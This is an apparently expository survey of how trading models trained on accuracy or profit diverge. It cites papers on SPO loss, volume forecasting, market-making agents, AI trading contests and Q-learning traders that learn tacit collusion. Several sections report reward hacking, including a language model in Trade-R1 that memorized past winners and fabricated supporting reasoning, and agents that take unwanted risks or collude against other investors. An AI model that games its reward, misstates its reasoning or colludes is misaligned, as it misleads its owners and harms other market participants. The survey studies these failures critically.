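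If a model gains G on an average correct day and loses L on an average wrong day, it breaks even at an accuracy of L/(G + L). The first model would have needed to be right about 86% of the time to break even, and the second only 14%. *Directional Price Forecasting in the Continuous Intraday Market* (2025) gives a similar example, in which two correct forecasts earn €1 and €2 and a wrong one loses €10. It therefore reports simulated profit alongside accuracy.

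A forecast with a smaller error can be less profitable to trade on. If a stock rises 0.1%, trading on a forecast of a 0.1% fall loses money, while trading on a forecast of a 1.1% rise makes money. Yet the first forecast is off by only 0.2 percentage points and the second by a full point, which makes the second's squared error 25 times as large.

A high accuracy figure may not even indicate skill. *When Directional Accuracy Lies* (2026) investigates a stock-forecasting model that had seemed about 80% accurate. When the study recreated the effect, prices rose in about 70% of the test cases, and the model was no more accurate than always predicting a rise.

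### Early work on profit as the measure

In *Economic Forecast Evaluation*, Leitch and Tanner (1991) examined why firms paid for professional forecasts when, by the usual error statistics, a naive model often did about as well. They measured the profits that forecasts would have earned and found only a very weak relationship between those profits and the error statistics. The firms may therefore have been buying something useful that the statistics did not measure. In interest-rate forecasting, profit was highly correlated with predicting the direction of rates correctly, so directional accuracy can be a good proxy in a market where gains and losses are of similar size.

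*Just what are we optimizing, anyway?* (1998) calls an unsuitable optimization criterion one of the most common errors in automated trading, and one of the easiest to correct. *Economic and Statistical Measures of Forecast Accuracy* argues for judging forecasts by the decisions they lead to, an idea that meteorologists already used but economics textbooks hardly mentioned.

*Using a Financial Training Criterion Rather than a Prediction Criterion* (Bengio, 1997) changes the training of a trading system that has a prediction module followed by a trading module. In the two-step design, engineers adjust the prediction module until no small change would reduce its squared error. A small change would usually still raise profit at that point, because the settings that minimize error also maximize profit only by coincidence.

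Bengio's alternative was to train both modules on profit. If C is the financial criterion, y the predictions and θ the prediction module's parameters, the chain rule gives

∂C/∂θ = the sum over all examples of (∂C/∂y) × (∂y/∂θ).

The first factor measures how much a change in a prediction would alter profit once the trading module has acted on it. Training therefore mainly corrects the predictions that affect profit. The criterion was the logarithm of the portfolio's growth, after a charge of 1% each time the system bought or sold a stock. Because of this charge, the cost of reaching next month's portfolio depends on what the system holds now.

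In experiments with 35 Canadian stocks, Bengio got better results from training a system to maximize financial returns than from training it to minimize prediction error. His theoretical argument covers only the training data, however, and a system that earns more on that data may not earn more on new data.

### A more accurate model that earned less

In *The Losing Winner*, a NeurIPS workshop paper, Jang, Kim and Zhang (2025) report this kind of divergence in a language model. They gave Bitcoin's daily prices, trading volume and technical indicators to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model with about 3 billion parameters, and had it classify the next day as bullish, bearish or "consolidation" (roughly flat).

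The training had two stages. In the first, the model saw past days with the correct labels and learned to give those labels a higher probability. The second stage was reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if the model classified the day correctly and used the required format, and 0 otherwise. A penalty kept the model from changing too much from its first-stage version. The finished model was significantly more accurate than the original, untrained one, but had a lower cumulative return in simulated trading.

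Jang and colleagues blame "objective mismatch" and reward hacking, since the reward did not depend on risk or on how far the price moved. Such a reward can favour the less profitable model. For example, if Bitcoin is flat on 60 of 100 days, rises 4% on 20 and falls 4% on 20, a model that always predicts "flat" is right on 60 days and never trades. A second model predicts "bullish" on 50 days, of which 14 are rises, 6 are falls and 30 are flat, and "flat" on the other 50. It earns 32% before costs, but the binary reward would favour the first model because the second is right on only 44 days.

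It is hard to tell whether something like this happened to the Bitcoin model. The abstract of *The Losing Winner* does not give the size of either difference, the trading rule, the costs or the test period. With a single asset, luck is also a serious possible explanation. If Bitcoin's daily moves have a standard deviation of 2.5%, and one model holds Bitcoin on half the days of a year while the other holds cash, the difference between their returns would have a standard deviation of about 34 percentage points from luck alone.

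The original model may also have earned more just by answering "bullish" more often while Bitcoin was rising. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) tests for this in other trading agents by separating the return due to market exposure from alpha, the return beyond it. None of its runs had a significant alpha, and one year of a single run was not enough to distinguish most of the models. Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, warn that short test periods and small selections of stocks have made LLM-based strategies look better than they are.

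A test on one asset is therefore too little evidence for the term "reward hacking." The term would fit, at least loosely, if the training caused the lower return. To show that, researchers would need to find the same result across several assets and periods, with both models similarly exposed to the market, and show that the trained model lost ground mainly on days with large moves. Even then, the model learned to classify days as its designers intended, without finding a loophole, and the mistake was to use classification as a stand-in for profit.

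### When accuracy is a useful guide

In some experiments, accuracy and profit rise together. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) asked language models to pick the better performers among the 35 large Spanish companies in the IBEX index. Structured prompts raised average accuracy to 57.9%, and prompts that told the models to reason step by step produced both the best classifications and the best portfolios.

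The relationship between forecast accuracy and trading performance can also break down when the market changes. Yang (2026), in *When Valid Signals Fail*, used a language model to turn news and company filings into numbers, and tuned its prompt so that the numbers would rank stocks by their later returns. The ranking remained predictive on new data, with a correlation above 0.15. But during an economic shock, a trading agent that used these numbers did worse than one that used only prices. Its performance recovered in a calmer period.

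The trading rule can also greatly affect results. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) kept a prediction-market agent's forecasts fixed and changed how the agent selected bets, sized them and limited its risk. The results improved materially, though the sample was modest. In *ForecastGym* (2026), a fixed rule placed bets based on forecasts by GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model. The bets lost 13.8 cents per dollar staked if each was sold at the next update, and 5.7 cents if each was held until the question was settled. The second figure has a 95% interval from a loss of 28.7 cents to a gain of 19.1 cents, so the smaller loss may be due to luck. Because returns depend on the trading rule as well as the forecasts, the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) recommends reporting forecast quality separately from returns.

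### Training on the cost of the decision

Decision-focused learning generalizes Bengio's idea to any problem in which a program makes a forecast and then optimizes. The training loss is the cost of the decision that the forecast leads to. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, define such a loss for problems with a linear objective. Let r be the true returns, r̂ the forecast and w*(r̂) the portfolio that would be best if the forecast were correct. The loss, which they call the SPO loss, is

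r·w*(r) − r·w*(r̂),

the return on the best portfolio minus the return on the one actually chosen. (They write it in terms of costs to minimize, which only reverses the signs.) It is zero whenever the forecast leads to the best decision, however inaccurate the forecast is.

Suppose a fund must put all its money in one of two stocks, which will return 1% and 2%. The table gives the squared error, the SPO loss, and a substitute loss called SPO+ for each of three forecasts.

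| Forecast returns | Squared error | SPO loss (percentage points) | SPO+ loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6% and 1.5% | 0.61 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 1.9% and 2.0% | 0.81 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 5% and 9% | 65 | 0 | 0 |

The first forecast has the smallest squared error but is the only one that picks the wrong stock. The third is unrealistic, but it still picks the right stock, so it does no harm to a fund that has to invest all its money.

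The SPO loss is the right quantity to measure, but it works badly as a training target. Neural networks learn by adjusting their parameters in small steps that lower the loss. If the forecast for the first stock drops from 1.60% to 1.59%, the fund still buys it and the SPO loss stays at 1, so the loss doesn't show that the change helped. The loss then jumps from 1 to 0 when the forecast for the second stock becomes the higher of the two. *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (Liu and Grigas, 2021) describes the SPO loss as typically nonconvex and possibly discontinuous. Nonconvexity means that training can get stuck at a poor solution.

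SPO+ is a convex substitute for the SPO loss and is never smaller than it. In this example it equals the larger of 0 and 1 − 2d, where d is the forecast lead of the second stock over the first, in percentage points. Every small increase in d therefore lowers SPO+ until it reaches zero at half a percentage point, which is half the true gap. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that, under mild conditions and with unlimited data, minimizing SPO+ also minimizes the SPO loss. The later paper bounds how far a model with a nearly minimal SPO+ loss can be from the best decisions.

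In experiments that included portfolio selection, Elmachtoub and Grigas found the largest gains where the prediction model was misspecified, meaning that it could not represent the true relationship. With a linear objective, a model that correctly predicts expected returns already leads to the best decision, so accuracy is a good target. But a misspecified model must make errors for some inputs, and the loss used in training determines which ones.

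### Forecasting volume to save on trading costs

In *Trading Volume Alpha*, Goyenko, Kelly and colleagues (2025) provide some of the most detailed evidence that training on an economic objective can be worthwhile. They forecast how much of each stock will trade the next day, because a fund moves the price less when it trades in a busier market. In their cost model, buying 10% of a day's volume raises the price by 1%. A fund can trade all the way to its target portfolio, or trade less and move the price less. The economic loss for each stock is the cost of trading plus a penalty for falling short of the target.

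Suppose a fund wants to buy $1 million of a stock and assigns a penalty proportional to the square of any shortfall, reaching $10,000 if it buys none. The table shows the fund's total loss for a thinly traded stock and a heavily traded one if it trades the amount its volume forecast implies.

| Actual volume | Correct forecast | Forecast four times too high | Forecast four times too low |
|---|---|---|---|
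| $2.5 million | $8,000 | $12,500 | $9,000 |
| $40 million | $2,000 | $2,250 | $3,125 |

The four mistakes have the same squared error in log volume, the usual statistical measure. But overestimating the volume of the thin stock costs the fund an extra $4,500, while the other mistakes cost between $250 and about $1,100. A model trained on the economic loss should therefore forecast lower volume for stocks that might be thinly traded.

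The data cover about 4,700 stocks from 2018 to 2022, or 4.4 million daily observations, with 175 predictors such as past volume, company characteristics and earnings dates. Goyenko and colleagues trained on the first three years and tested on the last two. They trained neural networks on squared error, then continued training them on the economic loss with the same data.

The best statistical model predicted nearly 20% of the variation in volume around its five-day average. After economic training at the setting suited to a $1 billion fund, its forecasts were slightly less accurate than the five-day average but led to better decisions. The retrained version closed 68.8% of the gap in economic loss between the five-day average and perfect foresight, compared with 29.5% for the statistical version. At the setting for a $10 million fund, the statistical version led to worse decisions than the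 five-day average, even though its forecasts were more accurate.

They then simulated a strategy with a weak signal about which stocks would rise and compared its annual return after trading costs.

| Fund size | Five-day average | Trained on statistical error | Then trained on economic loss | Perfect foresight of volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 3.88% | 3.79% | 4.68% | 6.47% |
| $1 billion | 6.47% | 7.55% | 8.95% | 9.89% |
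| $100 million | 11.19% | 11.25% | 11.77% | 12.54% |
| $10 million | 13.20% | 13.09% | 13.30% | 13.56% |

For the $1 billion fund, economic training added 1.4 percentage points a year compared with statistical training, and the Sharpe ratio (average excess return divided by its volatility) rose from 3.26 to 4.53. The smallest fund gained little because its trades hardly move prices. At the $1 billion size, economic training didn't help a simpler network with only eight predictors, which earned 7.20% with it and 7.30% without it.

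These returns are simulated, and the strategy was designed to be extremely profitable before costs, so the differences between methods are more informative than the returns themselves. The simulation also calculates trading costs with the same formula as the economic loss. It shows that a network can learn to minimize that formula on new data, but a real fund's costs also depend on bid-ask spreads and on how urgently it trades. The economic loss is therefore still a proxy for profit, though a closer one than squared error.

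### Noise in the profit signal

Critics of training on profit argue that profit is a noisier signal than forecast error, and that a model trained on it is more likely to overfit, or learn accidents of the past data. In the ten-day example, the second model made all its gains on four days. If two of those calls had gone the other way, its 9% gain would have been a 3% loss. Training on profit strongly reinforces whatever the model did on such days, whether or not it would work again.

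Profit is a noisier measure of a model's skill than accuracy. Suppose a model predicts the market's direction correctly on 52% of days, regardless of the size of the move. If daily returns are normally distributed with a mean of zero, the model's accuracy takes about 2,500 trading days, or ten years, to reach two standard errors above 50%. Its profit takes about 3,900 days to reach two standard errors above zero, even without trading costs. The difference is larger with real returns, which include more extreme days than a normal distribution does.

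Bengio drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts. He argued that because data are scarce and noisy, a small model should not waste its few parameters on predictions that don't affect any trade. The evidence since then is mixed. Dorion and Bengio (2003), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent on a Portfolio Management Training Criterion*, report that a thorough comparison by Nicolas Chapados in 2000 found the forecasting approach better by a statistically significant margin, although some versions of the decision-trained model did equally well. When they trained a network directly on the Sharpe ratio, the ratio improved only very slowly, and a second training method soon got stuck.

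Goyenko and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty. Their economic loss depends on volume, which is fairly predictable, and takes the target portfolio as given, so random price movements don't enter training. They also start from a network that has already learned to forecast, because training on the economic loss from scratch was generally less robust. Their success is good evidence for training on trading costs but weaker evidence for training on returns, which are barely predictable from day to day. Reinforcement-learning traders that learn from realized returns are exposed to all the noise in those returns.

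## Trading agents trained on profit itself

Rewarding a reinforcement-learning agent with the money it makes, rather than for accuracy, removes the flaw in *The Losing Winner*, whose reward did not depend on the size of price moves. But realized profit depends partly on luck, and the agent may fail to learn a good policy even from a perfectly accurate reward. Realized profit also doesn't account for the risks the firm took or any legal trouble still to come.

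### Luck in the reward

Suppose an agent has to choose between two stocks, and one has a 1 percentage point higher expected return over the next ten trading days. If the difference between their actual returns has a standard deviation of 10 points, the worse stock will still earn more 46% of the time. The agent would need about 400 separate ten-day periods, or 16 years of data, to tell the two apart at two standard errors.

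In *Trade-R1*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Instruct, a language model with about 8 billion parameters, to pick Chinese stocks. Each day it read a summary of news and market data and one of 15 investment styles, such as looking for reliable dividends or for troubled companies with new managers. The reward was the return on its picks over the next ten days, minus trading costs and the return on the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies. Training covered July 2024 to June 2025. The test covered the next four months in China and also in the US, a market it had not trained on.

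For each prompt, the model gave eight answers, and training raised the probability of those that scored above the group's average. Even when all eight are equally good, some score above average by luck, and training reinforces them. Generating more answers doesn't help much, because the training year contains only about 24 separate ten-day periods. The model gets a high reward whenever it picks a stock that did well all year, whatever the reason for the pick.

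The table gives average results for the original model and three versions trained on different rewards. A second language model judged the reasoning, and the hallucination rate measures how much of it was unsupported.

| Training reward | Return, China | Return, US | Hallucination rate, China | Hallucination rate, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 32.60% | 16.90% | 0.019 | 0.069 |
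| Return only | 37.62% | 12.63% | 0.225 | 0.141 |
| Return plus a fixed bonus for reasoning | 39.38% | 11.40% | 0.004 | 0.092 |
| Return weighted by reasoning | 37.76% | 15.34% | 0.001 | 0.080 |

Training on returns alone added 5 percentage points in China and subtracted more than 4 in the US. Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking and argue that the model memorized stocks that had done well during training and made up reasons for buying them. The sharp rise in hallucination fits that account, as does the drop in the judge's score for how well the evidence, reasoning and decision agreed, which fell from 0.897 to 0.437 in China.

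However, over four months in China, the return-only model earned almost exactly as much as the model with the best reasoning, so bad reasoning apparently did not reduce its earnings there. A firm would still have reason to worry, because it could not learn from the model's explanations why the model was buying a stock, and profits that depend on stocks that did well last year may stop when the market turns.

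The reasoning-weighted reward uses the return r and the judge's agreement score s, which runs from 0 to 1:

reward = r × (0.5 + s) if r is positive, and r × (2 − s) otherwise.

A 4% gain therefore counts as 6% when the reasoning is perfect and 2% when none of it is supported. A 4% loss counts as 4% in the first case and 8% in the second. Multiplying r by s instead would let the model shrink its losses by reasoning badly. When Sun and colleagues tried this, the agreement score averaged 0.711 on profitable picks and 0.578 on losing ones.

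The formula is itself flawed because it magnifies gains more than losses once s is above 0.75. When the reasoning is perfect, a stock that is equally likely to gain or lose 4% brings an average reward of 1%, and one that is equally likely to gain or lose 8% brings 2%, although neither has any expected profit. The model's average score in China was 0.974, so it had some incentive to take risks. Its largest fall from a peak there was 12.0%, compared with 10.9% for the return-only model and 9.8% for the original, but the three models did not rank in this order in the US.

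On US stocks, the reasoning-weighted model did better than the return-only one, but its 15.34% was still below the untrained model's 16.90%. Both figures have a standard deviation of about 4 points across runs, so their ranges overlap widely and the training may have made no difference. The standard deviations also understate the uncertainty, because every run traded in the same four months, which contain only about eight separate ten-day periods. Sun and colleagues stopped training at a preset step and leave open whether a model trained for longer would learn to fool the judge.

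The returns look less impressive after adjusting for risk. The CSI 300 gained only 17.91% during the test, but its Sharpe ratio of 3.31 was higher than that of any model in the Chinese comparison.

### A correct reward that the agent fails to learn

Wong and Campajola (2026), in *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, removed most of the randomness from the reward. In their simulated market, a broker fills orders from an informed trader and from uninformed clients, then trades on the open market to reduce the resulting inventory. Trading quickly is expensive, but trading slowly leaves the broker exposed to price changes. Other researchers had already solved this model mathematically, so Wong and Campajola could compare an agent's trading with the known best rate for each situation.

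The broker tries to maximize its expected final cash plus the market value of its inventory, minus a penalty on the square of any inventory left at the end. Wong and Campajola divided this total into rewards for 5,000 short steps. They left out unpredictable price changes, which average zero and would only have added noise. They confirmed that the step rewards added up correctly and that dividing time into steps hardly changed the best action.

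The agents trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning method, for 4 million steps each. Without uninformed clients, a simple network came close to the correct policy, with a typical error of 5.5 on a scale of trading rates from −100 to 100. When uninformed clients sent random orders, the typical error rose to 20.4, and the average payoff was −7.06, compared with 0.13 for the correct policy. A network with a memory did even worse, with an average payoff of −39.19.

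To check whether the networks were too small to represent the right policy, Wong and Campajola trained them to copy the correct actions. The simple network then ran the broker with a typical error of only about 2. This test had no uninformed orders either, so it doesn't prove that the network could have handled the harder case that includes them. It probably could have, because the correct trading rate is a weighted sum of a few known quantities, with weights that change over time, and uninformed orders add just one more term.

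The critic, a second network that PPO trains to estimate future reward, is a more likely source of trouble. Wong and Campajola took 120 situations, picked two trading rates for each, and simulated which rate did better. The critic's choice matched the simulation's 51.7% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. The critic could distinguish good situations from bad ones, but improving the agent's policy requires identifying the better action within a situation.

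Small changes to the reward didn't help. Multiplying every reward by 100 made the payoff worse in all five training runs, even though it doesn't change the best policy. Adding hints calculated from the known solution raised the average payoff by 1.57, but the 95% interval, from −5.00 to 8.14, includes zero.

Wong and Campajola also had PPO start from the known solution. They halved the broker's trading cost, kept the old policy fixed and had PPO learn a correction to it. The payoff rose in all five runs, from 0.296 to an average of 0.302, but the best policy for the new cost would have earned 0.530, so the correction closed 2.22% of the gap. When they raised the cost by half instead, the correction made no reliable difference.

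The reward was correct in this case, but the agent failed to learn the right policy. A firm that saw only the losses might have changed the reward unnecessarily. Wong and Campajola could avoid that mistake because they already knew the right policy, but firms usually turn to reinforcement learning when nobody knows it. Their results cover only PPO in a limited range of settings, so another training method might succeed.

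### Market makers that speculate

Spooner, Fearnley and colleagues (2018), in *Market Making via Reinforcement Learning*, give an example of an agent that follows a profit reward into risks its owner doesn't want. They split a market maker's profit over a short interval into two parts:

profit = earnings from the spread + inventory × change in the middle price.

A market maker is supposed to make its money from the spread between its buying and selling prices. But gains and losses from price changes on its inventory are often much larger, so an agent rewarded for total profit may build up a large inventory and bet on where the price is going.

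Spooner and colleagues' remedy was to remove a fraction η of any inventory gain from the reward while counting losses in full. Suppose the agent earns $20 from the spread while holding 1,000 shares, and the price is equally likely to rise or fall by 5 cents. Its profit is $70 or −$30, an average of $20, the same as with no inventory. With η at 0.6, the reward is $40 or −$30, an average of only $5. Holding the shares therefore lowers the expected reward by $15, and holding twice as many would lower it by $30. Reducing gains and losses equally would leave the average at $20 and give the agent no reason to hold less. Spooner and colleagues found that this symmetric version made the original agent's faults worse.

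The tests used 2010 order-book data for ten European stocks. The asymmetric reward reduced the standard deviation of daily profit on all ten stocks, by 64% to 97%, compared with the plain profit reward. Average profit rose on five stocks and fell on the other five. On HSBC, an average daily loss of 12.45 became a gain of 13.88, in units of 10,000 times the market spread. On Santander, the average gain fell from 39.59 to 5.79.

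The apparent loss of profit on Santander may be noise. The larger average had a standard deviation of 255.68 over a test of about 40 days. If the days were independent, its standard error was about 40, so the agent's true average could easily have been zero. The second agent's average of 5.79 had a standard error of about 2, so a firm could be fairly confident that this agent made money but had little evidence that the first did.

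The asymmetric reward seems to work by penalizing the agent for risk and by removing some of the luck from the reward, which makes learning easier. During training on HSBC, rewards became increasingly erratic under the plain profit reward but settled down under the asymmetric one. This may explain how a deliberately inaccurate measure of profit can lead to more of it. The simulator left out fees and assumed that the agent's orders had no effect on the market, so the profits are less reliable than the comparison between the two rewards.

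*Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) later compared rewards over 150 trading sessions and also found that an agent rewarded for plain profit did much worse than the others on both profit and inventory. The asymmetric reward of Spooner and colleagues came second for profit but controlled inventory poorly. A direct penalty on the amount held controlled inventory better but earned less. The study's own reward, which also took inventory into account, earned the most.

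*Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses a direct penalty, γ times the number of shares held. Its reward still counts gains and losses on inventory at every step. If it counted only cash and the penalty, the reward would not reflect the inventory's value until the end of the session, making it hard to tell which earlier trades had been mistakes.

### Agents that learn to collude

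A profit reward also doesn't account for whether a trading strategy is legal. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated traders that each tried to maximize their own profit and could not communicate. The traders learned to trade less aggressively, so they all earned more than they would have by competing.

Suppose two traders know that an asset is worth $1 more than its current price, and every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by 1 cent. Both pay the final price.

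| | Shares bought by A | Shares bought by B | Price rise | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 33,333 | 33,333 | 66.7 cents | $11,111 | $11,111 |
| Both hold back | 25,000 | 25,000 | 50 cents | $12,500 | $12,500 |
| Only B holds back | 37,500 | 25,000 | 62.5 cents | $14,063 | $9,375 |

When both compete, neither can gain by changing its order alone. Both would earn more by buying 25,000 shares, as a cartel would, but then each could make an extra $1,563 by buying more while the other held back. Rational traders who met only once would therefore compete. Dou and colleagues measure collusion by how far profit has moved from the competitive level towards the cartel level:

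(profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit).

The measure is 0 under competition and 1 for a perfect cartel. A profit of $12,000 in the example would score 0.64. Here, a perfect cartel of two earns only 12.5% more than competitors do, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean much extra profit.

The simulated market has two informed traders in its basic version. It also has noise traders, who buy and sell at random, and investors who ignore news and buy when the price is below its usual level and sell when it is above. A market maker sets the price. The informed traders are Q-learning agents. Each keeps a table with an estimated value for each action in each situation, and after every trade it moves the relevant estimate slightly towards the result it got. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate and sometimes tries a random one, though less and less often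 over time.

Dou and colleagues found two ways in which these agents came to collude. One depends on punishment. Each agent knows the previous price and the asset's actual value. If the price moved only moderately towards that value, the agents trade cautiously in the next round. If it moved a lot, somebody probably traded aggressively, and they all respond by trading aggressively for a while. An agent that trades aggressively while the others are cautious gains once, then loses the benefit of their caution. The agents learn this strategy without being programmed to follow it. Early in training, they find that aggressive trading is profitable against rivals who act at random. It becomes less profitable once they all do it, and by occasionally experimenting they learn that caution earns more after a moderate price move.

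Agents can punish one another only if prices reveal what the others did. Punishment therefore appears only when there is little noise trading and investors who ignore news play a large part in the market. It is stronger when there are fewer informed traders and when the agents give more weight to future profit.

When prices reveal less, the agents still collude, but by mistake. Suppose aggressive trading is worth $100 on average, cautious trading is worth $90, and each new result has a weight of 1% in the estimate. If an aggressive trade happens to lose $5,000, the estimate for aggressive trading drops to $49. The agent switches to caution and rarely trades aggressively again, so the estimate stays too low. If the trade gains $5,000, the estimate rises to $149, but the agent keeps trading aggressively and later results bring the estimate back down. Only bad luck therefore has a lasting effect.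 Because all the agents become too cautious, they all earn more than they would by competing. More noise strengthens this kind of collusion. Dou and colleagues call it "artificial stupidity", and call collusion through punishment "artificial intelligence".

Fortune (2025) reported the result as bots forming price-fixing cartels. The columnist Aaron Brown objected to this kind of language in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), asking how there can be collusion when Dou and colleagues themselves report no agreement, communication or intent. Dou and colleagues define collusion by behaviour. The agents must earn more than they would by competing, and each must be able to make a short-term gain at the others' expense. They accept that the mistaken kind might not count as collusion under a definition used in earlier research. Brown's objection is stronger for that kind,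 because nothing in those agents' behaviour deters a rival from competing. The objection matters less for other investors, who face a less liquid market and less accurate prices in both cases.

### From the simulation to real markets

Dou and colleagues ran each simulation until no agent had changed its strategy for a million periods in a row, which took between 20 million and 50 billion periods. If a period lasted one second, the shortest run would take more than three years of normal US trading hours, and the longest about 8,500 years. Few firms would let an agent learn that slowly with real money. Dou and colleagues reply that firms train such agents in simulated markets before using them. But a firm would have to guess how rivals behave to build its simulation, so an agent might learn to punish simulated rivals that behave nothing like the real ones.

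In a March 2025 version of the study, Dou and colleagues described it as a proof of concept. The agents in that version all used the same algorithm and settings, which helps collusion but isn't strictly necessary for it. Real firms might end up with similar agents by buying from the same supplier or building on the same models.

The March version also argues that no firm would want to break up the mistaken kind of collusion by adopting a better algorithm, because its rivals would follow and everyone's profit would fall. This seems to overestimate how far ahead firms look. The first firm to test a more aggressive trader would make more money until its rivals caught up, and it might not know that it had been colluding. Collusion by punishment should survive such a test better, but it needs quieter markets. The former SEC chair Gary Gensler has said that high-frequency trading machines already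 cooperate without human input. His claim is a reason to look for this behaviour in trading records, but it doesn't show how common or profitable the behaviour is.

### Whether collusion serves the firm

If nobody ever penalizes the firm, collusion gives the owner the higher profit they asked for, mostly at other people's expense. According to the March version, when agents collude by punishment the extra profit comes mainly from investors who ignore news, and when they collude by mistake it comes mainly from noise traders. The firm's objective would then be correctly specified but harmful to others, as with an exchange that fakes its volume and gains real customers.

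Dou and colleagues think current US law leaves such a firm fairly safe. Competition law applies to financial markets, but enforcers look for communication between the parties or evidence that they shared an intention, and these agents provide neither. However, if the firm's staff noticed the pattern and kept the system running because it was profitable, a prosecutor would have evidence of something closer to intent.

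Suppose the two traders in the example meet 1,000 times a year. Holding back earns each about $1.4 million more a year than competing, or $6.9 million over five years. If getting caught would cost a firm $50 million in fines, damages and legal fees, collusion loses money on average once the chance of getting caught is above 14%. Nobody can estimate that chance well for conduct that no court has yet clearly classified, and new rules could change it while the agent is running.

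An agent could not learn the expected fine for illegal trading from its trading results, because the penalty would come once, years later, for thousands of trades that each looked profitable at the time. Until then, its training data would contain no penalties. Many firms also treat the law as a limit on how they may earn money and would not break it even if the expected fine were small. Subtracting that fine from the reward would still misstate these firms' objective, because the agent would break the law whenever the profit exceeded the expected fine.

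## Language models trading with real money

Some developers skip numerical rewards and tell a language model to make money. They connect a general-purpose model such as Claude or Gemini to a trading account. At regular intervals, a program puts prices, the state of the account and sometimes news into a prompt. The model replies with orders in a fixed format, and the program sends them to the exchange.

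Developers train these models to continue text and then to follow instructions, not to raise trading volume, forecast accuracy or profit. The owner states the true objective fairly directly, but "make money" doesn't give a value for γ, the owner's aversion to risk, so the model's existing tendencies determine how much risk the account takes. Losses usually suggest an incapable system more than a wrong objective, though those tendencies can act like an objective that nobody chose.

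### Alpha Arena

The startup Nof1 runs a series of public trading contests called Alpha Arena. In the first, which began in October 2025 and lasted 17 days, six models each traded perpetual futures on six cryptocurrencies with $10,000 of real money. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, the software prompted each model for a decision every two to three minutes, with instructions to maximize profit. The prompt contained prices, technical indicators, expected fees and the model's own Sharpe ratio, but no news and no record of earlier decisions. The model could buy, sell short, hold or close a position. For each trade it also chose the size, leverage and exit plan, and stated its confidence.

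On 19 October, Claude Sonnet 4.5 bought 0.62 bitcoin for about $67,000, more than six times the value of its account. Over the next 15 hours and 44 minutes, the software prompted it for a decision 443 times, and Claude kept the position every time. The position closed automatically at its target price for a gain of about $1,800 before fees. Claude still finished the contest down $3,081.

Only two of the six models made money, according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*. Together, the six lost $16,829, or 28% of their starting $60,000. Luck played a large part. A week before the end, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek had both doubled their money, but they ended with gains of only 22% and 5%. If prices move 3% on a typical day, the return on an account that stays long or short throughout with fivefold leverage has a standard deviation of about 62% over 17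 days.

Nof1 then held four contests in trading US technology stocks, which Bloomberg's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* described in May 2026. Eight models each received $10,000 per contest and traded for two weeks. The accounts lost about a third of their combined $320,000, and only 6 of the 32 results were profitable. In the contest that showed models how their rivals were doing, xAI's Grok 4.20 earned the best return with 158 trades, while Qwen made 1,418 trades under the same prompt.

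Grok made money in all four contests and gained 12% on average, according to a post by Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, reproduced in ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament*. The other seven models therefore made a profit only twice in 28 attempts and lost roughly 40% on average. Grok's four results are not independent, because the contests covered similar stocks, apparently over the same two weeks. One good guess about the market could have made money in all of them.

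### How much of the losses came from fees

Protos reports fees for only two models in the cryptocurrency contest, but it says Qwen's were the highest, at $1,654, so that is the upper limit for every other model. The table is based on the assumption that the published results are after fees.

| Model | Result | Fees | Result without fees | Share of loss due to fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −$6,267 | At most $1,654 | −$4,613 or worse | At most 26% |
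| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −$5,671 | $1,331 | −$4,340 | 23% |
| Grok 4 | −$4,531 | At most $1,654 | −$2,877 or worse | At most 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −$3,081 | At most $1,654 | −$1,427 or worse | At most 54% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | +$489 | At most $1,654 | +$2,143 at most | No loss |
| Qwen3-Max | +$2,232 | $1,654 | +$3,886 | No loss |

All four models that lost money would have done so even without fees. Gemini made 238 trades, compared with Claude's 38, but fees account for less than a quarter of Gemini's loss. Fees had a larger effect on Qwen's result, taking 43% of its trading gains.

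The contest probably understates how much these models trade by default, because Nof1 had already tried to curb excessive trading. In early test runs, trading costs dominated the results because the models took quick, tiny gains that fees wiped out. Nof1 changed the prompt to require an exit plan and encourage fewer, larger positions. It also introduced leverage and tied position size to the model's stated confidence.

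Larger positions don't make trading cheaper in percentage terms. If an exchange charges 0.05% to open a position and 0.05% to close it, the price has to move 0.1% for the trade to break even, whatever the leverage. So the changes help only if the model trades less often or waits for bigger moves. The model's stated confidence is also a poor guide to position size, since Nof1 found that it seemed unrelated to performance.

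### An agent that lost more than random trading

*PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) replayed four episodes from Kalshi, a US exchange for contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. The episodes covered the price of bitcoin, New York's temperature and two football markets. Each agent started every episode with $1,000 and could trade every five minutes.

| Agent | Contracts traded | Total result | Result per contract |
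|---|---|---|---|
| Language model (GPT-4.1 nano) | 2,077 | −$110.62 | −5.3 cents |
| Random orders | 83 | −$5.13 | −6.2 cents |
| Rule that bets on prices returning to their average | 714 | +$66.68 | +9.3 cents |

The language model lost more than 20 times as much in total as the random agent because it traded 25 times as much. Its loss per contract was slightly smaller. The random agent could order no more than three contracts at a time and hold no more than ten in any market, and these limits explain its small total loss more than its choice of trades does.

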